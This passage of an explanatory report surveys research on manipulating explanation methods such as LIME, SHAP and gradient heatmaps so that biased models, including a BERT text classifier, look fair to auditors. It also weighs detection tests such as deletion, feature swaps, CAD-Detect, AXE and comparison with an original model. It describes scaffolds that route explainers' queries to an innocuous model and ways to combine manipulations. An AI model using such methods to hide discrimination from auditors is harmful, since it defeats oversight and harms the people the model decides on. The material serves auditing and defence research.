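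### Why LIME changed on tabular data but should hold on text

Dimanov and colleagues' gradient penalty lowered gender's rank under LIME, but Wang and colleagues expected their facade not to affect LIME. The result and the expectation are compatible because LIME uses only a model's outputs. The penalty changed those outputs, perhaps because the network came to depend less on gender.

The facade, by contrast, hardly changes the outputs. Suppose that deleting "superb" from a review lowers BERT's logit difference by 4, and that the facade shifts the logit difference by at most 0.01 on any version of the text. The facade can then change that drop by at most 0.02, however large its gradient is.

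Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They trained the facade to have little effect on complete texts, but LIME queries the model with texts that have words missing, and the facade's outputs could be larger on those.

### Can one model fool every method at once?

The tampered text classifiers in *Tamp-X* fooled both gradient-based and query-based explanations. Other networks were successfully trained to falsify three attribution methods at once, sometimes with a loss of accuracy, but all three methods use the model's internals. Dimanov and colleagues' networks produced low attribution scores across the widest range of methods, but those scores may have been accurate.

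The loan model comes closer than its description suggests, because it can also mislead KernelSHAP. Take the woman with an income of 1 who paid 0.4 in tax, and use as background a man with an income of 0.5 who paid 0.2. The Shapley values depend on which output the auditor explains:

| Output explained | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.8 | 200.05 | −200 |
| Probability of approval | −0.28 | 0.43 | −0.57 |
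| Decision (1 if approved, 0 if refused) | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Gender looks as unimportant under KernelSHAP as under the gradient-based methods when KernelSHAP explains the score, but it ties for most important feature when KernelSHAP explains the decision. The enormous income and tax terms can only switch the decision between approval and refusal, so they can't hide gender's effect.

A developer could also combine two manipulations by putting a model with falsified gradients inside a scaffold. The auditor would see the false gradients at real inputs, and the scaffold would send LIME's queries to the innocuous model. The two manipulations don't obviously interfere with each other, though the scaffold's detector would still have trouble recognising SHAP's queries.

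However, no manipulation with perfect fidelity can fool every possible method. For example, Shapley values that stay on the data manifold define each $v(S)$ as the model's average output among real people who share the known features. If the manipulated model gives every real person the same output as the original, these averages don't change, so the attributions don't either.

But these attributions, like projected gradients, can't show whether a model uses gender or a title that always matches it. To find out, an auditor has to test unrealistic combinations, such as a man with the title "Ms", and a developer can change how the model behaves on those.

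Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that methods applied after training can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The problem of duplicate features supports this claim. But they overstate Anders and colleagues' theorem when they describe it as proof that no such method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The theorem covers only three methods, and Anders and colleagues also propose projected gradients as a defence.

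### Use outside research

The evidence for these manipulations comes from researchers' experiments, not from companies caught deceiving auditors. Popoola and Sheppard, who survey more than 300 publications, describe fairwashing, the use of misleading explanations to make an unfair model look fair, as a structural risk. When they introduce that risk, they cite research demonstrations and name no real company or audit. The lack of a named case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, since a company that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

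## How hard the manipulation is to detect

The difficulty of detecting a manipulated model depends mostly on how much access the developer gives the auditor. Some auditors see only the attributions, while others can query the model, test it on real data, inspect its weights or even compare it with the original model.

Manipulation is hard to detect from attributions alone. An auditor might be suspicious if a loan model's attributions are 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes when the total is −0.8, or if the attribution map for every photograph shows the number 42. But a developer can choose misleading attributions that are less conspicuous. Strange attributions don't prove tampering either, since stop words also get high scores in ordinary language models.

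Schneider and colleagues tried to detect altered Grad-CAM explanations by comparing them with explanations from 35 other networks. Carmichael and Scheirer describe two versions of this test. One was trained on explanations labelled as manipulated or genuine. The other checked whether a model's explanations were as useful as the other networks' explanations for reproducing its predictions. Schneider and colleagues concluded that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject.

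### Explanations that the company supplies

People often get a decision and a reason for it from a company's server, without access to the model. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the server to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. They prove that a single explanation from such a server can't rule out discrimination.

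The proof uses a new classifier for each request. Suppose the service refuses an applicant because of race. It can then make up a classifier that ignores race, refuses anyone whose other features exactly match this applicant's, and accepts everyone else. An explanation of that classifier fits the decision and never mentions race. "Because it is specifically you" isn't a very convincing reason, so Le Merrer and Trédan also build more natural substitutes out of decision trees. The applicant can check that the stated facts are true and fit the decision, but not that the same rule applies to other people.

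Repeated requests can expose the lie. If the service claims to refuse everyone who earns less than 30,000 and then accepts a white applicant who earns 25,000, its explanations conflict. Le Merrer and Trédan show that invented explanations must conflict somewhere, but that finding a conflict can be as hard as searching through every possible input. They simulated a user looking for conflicts in a neural network trained on the German credit data and report that the chance of finding one is low in practical settings.

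These results are about explanations that the service itself provides. They don't show that an auditor who queries the model and computes the attributions independently will also fail to detect the manipulation.

A company can also present a substitute model, such as a small decision tree, as a summary of its real one. The 2021 paper *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* studied substitutes built to make an unfair model look fair to one group of people. It found that testing the substitute on a different group wouldn't expose it, because its apparent fairness carries over. The paper suggested looking instead for subgroups in which the substitute often disagrees with the real model.

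Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, developed this idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. They proved that misleading substitutes are difficult to avoid as long as the real model is unfair. The test compares how closely the substitute matches the real model in different groups, and the difference between groups was much larger for deliberately misleading substitutes than for honest ones. The test also worked against a developer who knew about it and tried to evade it.

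A substitute that hides a gap in approval rates leaves traces because it must disagree with the real model about some people. Suppose the model approves 70% of men and 40% of women, and the substitute approves 70% of both. The substitute could agree with the model about every man, but it must disagree about at least 30% of women. A developer could hide this imbalance by having the substitute approve 55% of each group, so that it disagrees about 15% of each. An auditor who only counted disagreements would see no difference between the groups, but the substitute would reject men the model approves and approve women the model rejects.

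*Washing The Unwashable* studies a company that misdescribes its model without changing it, so the auditor can compare the description with the model. A manipulated model produces misleading attributions even when the auditor runs the explainer. Because the settings differ, the paper's proof doesn't mean that auditors can't detect model manipulation.

### Deleting the features that look important

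An auditor who can query the model can run a deletion test. If an attribution is right, deleting the features with the highest scores should damage the prediction faster than deleting features at random.

Heo and colleagues needed the original network for the main comparison in their deletion test. But an auditor with only the manipulated network could still have seen that its heatmap was worse than random deletion at identifying important pixels.

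The Top-k penalty made this manipulation easier for the test to detect. A developer who left some of the important pixels near the top of the ranking might produce a misleading map that still does better than random deletion.

The deletion test should also expose several other manipulations. Blanking out the top-left corner of a photograph shouldn't affect Lerma and Lucas's altered VGG19 much, although its heatmap highlights that corner. With the facade, deleting "the" should barely change a review's classification even if "the" has the highest gradient attribution. With the attention penalty, deleting "she" should change some predictions even though the word gets almost no attention.

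Failing the deletion test shows that an attribution is wrong, but not that somebody tampered with the model. Attributions for long prompts can be badly wrong even in an untampered language model. Deletion also creates artificial inputs, which can produce odd outputs from an untampered model, as with the tumour detector that classified masked brain scans as healthy.

A scaffold can distort the test itself by sending the altered inputs to its innocuous model. In January 2026, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues demonstrated this for two similar scores in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. PGI measures how much the output changes when the tester alters the features that an explanation marks as important. PGU measures the same for the features marked as unimportant, so a smaller change is better.

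One study built ten of Slack and colleagues' scaffolds and wrote explanations for them by hand, each naming one feature, such as the sensitive feature or a foil, as the most important. A good score should rate the explanation that names the sensitive feature above those that name a foil. PGI failed to do this for three of the ten scaffolds and PGU for seven. On COMPAS, with a scaffold built to fool SHAP, altering race changed the output by an average of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for the foil.

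Counting only three failures for PGI overstates how well it did. Some of the hand-written explanations named an ordinary feature, neither sensitive nor a foil. For two of the COMPAS scaffolds that PGI passed, these explanations scored 0.067 and 0.075, while the explanation naming race scored 0.006. If we include those comparisons, PGI gave the correct explanation clearly the highest score only for the four Communities and Crime scaffolds.

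### Changing only the sensitive feature

An auditor who suspects discrimination can test for it without attributions, by changing only the sensitive feature in a realistic record and checking whether the decision changes. In the manipulated loan model, changing a woman's recorded gender while keeping her income at 1 and her taxes at 0.4 raises her score from −0.8 to 1.0, so she gets the loan. The same test would expose a model whose output is flat around each value of the sensitive feature but changes steeply between them. In text, swapping the pronouns should expose a classifier whose low attention weights conceal its use of gender.

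Changing only race in a record and comparing the two decisions can also expose a scaffold. Slack and colleagues' LIME detector was trained to recognise records with noise in many fields, so it is unlikely to flag a record in which only race has changed. Both versions then go to the biased model, and the decision changes with race.

The detector might still flag the changed record as artificial if it contains an unusual combination of values, such as a woman listed as a "husband". This is more likely with a detector trained on SHAP's queries, because some of those also replace just one feature.

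An auditor who changes the race in a real record can detect the bias even if the biased model $f$ handles the original record and the innocuous model $\psi$ handles the changed one. Since $\psi$ ignores race, the auditor is in effect comparing the two models' decisions for the same person. If $\psi$'s decisions are random, they differ from $f$'s about half of the time, so about half of the decisions change. A more sensible $\psi$ would match $f$ more often, but it would still have to differ for the people whom $f$ treats differently because of race, because otherwise $f$ would have no bias to hide.

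An auditor should also try changing a harmless feature in a similarly unusual way. If that changes the decision just as often, the model may be reacting to unusual records in general rather than to race. This could be a sign of a scaffold, or the model could be unmanipulated but unreliable on unusual inputs.

Using real people avoids the problem. Le Merrer and Trédan describe the traditional test for a discriminatory bouncer, in which several people who differ only in a trait such as skin colour try to enter the club. Their records are all genuine, so a detector could flag them only by mistaking real customers for queries.

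The number of tests needed depends on how often the sensitive feature changes the model's decision. If a model uses race alone, one pair of applicants who differ only in race is enough. If race changes the decision for 1% of applicants, 100 randomly chosen pairs have a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and 300 pairs have a 95% chance.

Changing a suspected feature to see whether the model's output changes can miss discrimination through proxies. If the model uses an applicant's title, such as Mr. or Ms., instead of gender, changing gender alone won't affect the output, so the auditor has to change the title as well. The test is also poorly suited to falsified image heatmaps, because there is usually no single pixel to change and no obvious feature to suspect.

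### Accuracy and answers on real data

An auditor with labelled real data can measure accuracy, but this did not expose Heo and colleagues' networks. Their accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points, which an auditor without the original network could mistake for the result of an ordinary training run. Measuring accuracy would expose Slack and colleagues' scaffolds, but only because their biased models were one-line rules.

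Real data makes it easier to detect a scaffold from its answers. Carmichael and Scheirer's test, CAD-Detect, needs only the model's final decisions and a sample of realistic records. An input should usually get the same answer as similar real records, but a scaffold breaks this pattern because it answers an explainer's queries with a different model from the one it uses for real people.

For each input, the test finds the 15 most similar real records and looks at the model's answers for them. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same answer as the input, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the farthest with a different answer. The input's score is

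$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

If no neighbour has a particular answer, the test treats that distance as infinite. The score is therefore 1 when all the neighbours have the same answer as the input and 0 when none does. The test then compares the areas under the cumulative score distributions of held-out real records and the explainer's queries, which amounts to subtracting the queries' average score from the real records' average. A large positive difference suggests a scaffold.

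The table shows the differences. Where there are two figures, the first is for a scaffold with one foil and the second for a scaffold with two.

| Data | LIME, no scaffold | LIME, scaffold | SHAP, no scaffold | SHAP, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

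Any threshold from 0 to 0.12 identified every scaffold without a false alarm when the queries came from SHAP, but only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did so with LIME's queries. That range is too narrow to rely on, because the scores on either side of it varied by about 0.01 between runs. LIME's queries are so unlike real records that even a model without a scaffold produces unexpected outputs on them.

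The auditor also has to choose the threshold without knowing what an unmanipulated version of the model would score. Carmichael and Scheirer's comparison models without scaffolds were one-line rules. A more complicated model could behave less predictably on artificial inputs and score higher than those rules did, even without manipulation.

The test doesn't need much data. On COMPAS, its underlying scores hardly got worse when the auditor used only 10% of the available records, and the results stabilized after about 1,000 queries. But Carmichael and Scheirer note that realistic records can be expensive to collect, and that the auditor may have to send queries slowly to avoid suspicion. They didn't test a developer who uses the scaffold only some of the time.

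CAD-Detect should expose the loan model too, because the model's decisions on inputs that combine one applicant's income with another's taxes are largely unrelated to its decisions on similar real applicants. CAD-Detect would probably miss a logit shift, a facade or an attention penalty, because these leave the model's answers to such mixed inputs largely unchanged or consistent with its answers to real inputs.

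Another way to expose a scaffold is to make the explainer's queries more realistic. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to produce plausible records and a second network to reject the least convincing ones, then ran LIME on the rest. The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first, in percent.

| Data | Ordinary LIME | Realistic queries | Realistic queries, developer has the generator |
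|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0 | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| German credit | 0 | 60.8 | 28.8 |
| Communities and Crime | 0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

If race is absent from the explanations but ranks first when the queries become realistic, an auditor has good reason to look for a scaffold. The change is smaller when the developer can train the detector on records from the generator that produces those queries, but it shrinks by more than half only on German credit. On Communities and Crime, race rarely ranked first, but realistic queries put it among the top ten of about 100 features for 84% of communities, or 83% when the developer had the generator, compared with 9% under ordinary LIME.

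### Using only recorded decisions

Some newer methods avoid artificial inputs. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues propose a score called AXE, which tests whether the features an explanation ranks as important can predict the model's decisions. It finds the real records most similar to a person's on those features alone, then predicts that the person will get the same decision as most of them. If the model decides by race, matching records on race predicts its decisions well, unlike matching them on a random foil.

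In the tests where PGI and PGU gave misleading results, AXE ranked the correct explanation higher for all ten scaffolds. Explanations that named the sensitive feature scored between 0.955 and 1, and those that named a foil scored between 0.680 and 0.765. The foil scores for COMPAS are surprisingly high, because a random column should correctly predict a decision based on race only about half of the time. Part of the score may come from how the test picks neighbours, but this doesn't change the ranking.

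AXE rates an explanation that someone else has produced. In August 2026, *Rule of Thumb* introduced a method that produces its own from a record of past decisions. Rawal and colleagues fit a model of the form

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big)$$

where $C(x)$ is the decision, $G$ is a constant and $F$ turns the total into a probability. They hide features at random during training, so that the formula gives a reasonable guess for any subset $J$ of known features. The attribution for feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$, or how much knowing its value should change the guess.

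They tested it on the same ten biased models. The sensitive feature ranked first for every person in the six COMPAS and German credit tests, and for 89.5% to 91% of communities in the four Communities and Crime tests. A foil never ranked first. In the same tests, LIME and SHAP had rarely ranked the sensitive feature first, except for SHAP on COMPAS with two foils.

The perfect scores slightly overstate how well the method explains individual decisions. In earlier versions of the German credit scaffold built for SHAP, the foil determined the outcome for some applicants. If the same happened in these tests, the method wrongly attributed those decisions to gender, because it fits one formula to all applicants. This hardly matters to an auditor trying to find out whether the model discriminates.

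More seriously, both methods measure whether a feature predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses it. Begley and colleagues' network no longer depended on sex, but it could still use columns that reveal sex, such as relationship status. *Rule of Thumb* could therefore give sex a high score and raise a false alarm. It can also miss discrimination that cancels out. If a model refuses Black applicants in one half of the country and white applicants in the other, neither race nor location alone predicts its decisions. AXE could detect this discrimination if the explanation named both features.

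The scaffolds in these tests used only one sensitive feature, which is the easiest case for such methods. Still, a manipulation that doesn't change any real decision doesn't change the results of these methods either, however much it distorts the gradients. Rawal and colleagues argue that this makes the method suitable for regulators, because the EU AI Act often gives them access to datasets and recorded outputs but not the right to query a model freely.

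### Inspecting and disturbing the weights

An auditor with the model's code and weights could see a scaffold's detector and second model, or the extra connection that Lerma and Lucas added. The facade is harder to spot because the merged network has the same dimensions as an ordinary BERT-large. But no information passes between its two halves, so its weight matrices should contain large blocks of zeros, unless the developer fills those blocks with tiny random numbers. Fine-tuning adds neither extra parts nor blocks of zeros.

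An auditor with the weights can also compare different gradient-based attributions of the same model. If a feature highlighted in a logit's heatmap disappears when the auditor explains a logit difference instead, the model may contain a logit shift. If the gradient and Integrated Gradients highlight different words, it may contain a facade. Comparing the gradient with its projection onto the data's tangent space can also reveal a falsified gradient. But these attributions can disagree in unmanipulated models too, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate further.

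Heo and colleagues tested whether adding noise to the weights would reveal the manipulation. Earlier work had shown that a little noise in the input can reveal an adversarial input, because the misleading prediction is often unstable. A falsified heatmap might also be unstable if fine-tuning had balanced the weights very precisely to produce it.

Heo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of an ordinary ResNet50 and one they had fine-tuned to move its LRP heatmaps to the edge of the image. Accuracy fell in much the same way in both networks, and the false heatmaps didn't change radically. They concluded that detecting or undoing the manipulation would not be simple. They tested only one manipulated network, so noise might still reveal other manipulations. The loan model, for example, depends on two enormous terms cancelling almost exactly, so a 1% change in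 either weight could reverse its decisions.

### Retraining and comparing with the original

The auditor might train the suspect model further on ordinary data and see whether its attributions change, but either result is ambiguous. If they change, the training may have removed the manipulation or changed what the model relies on. If they stay the same, the original attributions may have been accurate, or the manipulation may have persisted, as a logit shift would.

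Distillation, training a new model to imitate the suspect's outputs, can remove some disguises but has a similar problem. Matching the suspect's probabilities doesn't require the student to copy a logit shift, and a student trained only on a scaffold's answers for real people should learn the biased model. But the student's attributions may differ from the suspect's simply because the two models reach the same decisions in different ways. For example, if gender and title always match, one model may use gender and the other title.

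Rawal and colleagues trained several models to imitate Amazon's product recommendations, in a setting where there was no suggestion of falsified attributions. Two of the models were random forests with the same accuracy, 69%, but their attributions differed widely. In one, whether Amazon owned the brand accounted for 85% of total importance and customer reviews for 6%. In the other, the brand accounted for 26%, reviews for 25% and a column of random noise for 23%. These were rough imitations, and more accurate ones might have disagreed less. But an auditor who compared a suspect model with just one imitation could easily mistake this kind of difference for tampering.

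Manipulation is much easier to detect if the auditor has the original model. The auditor can run both models on the same inputs, and if their predictions are nearly the same but their attributions are very different, manipulation is a likely explanation. The deletion test can then show whether both models still rely on the same features. Developers have good reason to withhold the original, but Heo and colleagues started from standard pretrained networks. An auditor who suspected that a model was made this way could obtain the same pretrained network and compare the two.

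Some manipulated models have no original for an auditor to compare them with. A developer can include the attention penalty from the start of training, or design a loan model with a redundant tax feature. The comparison can also miss a backdoor if the auditor tests only inputs without the trigger, although the gradient maps of Noppel and colleagues' networks might look suspicious even on those inputs.
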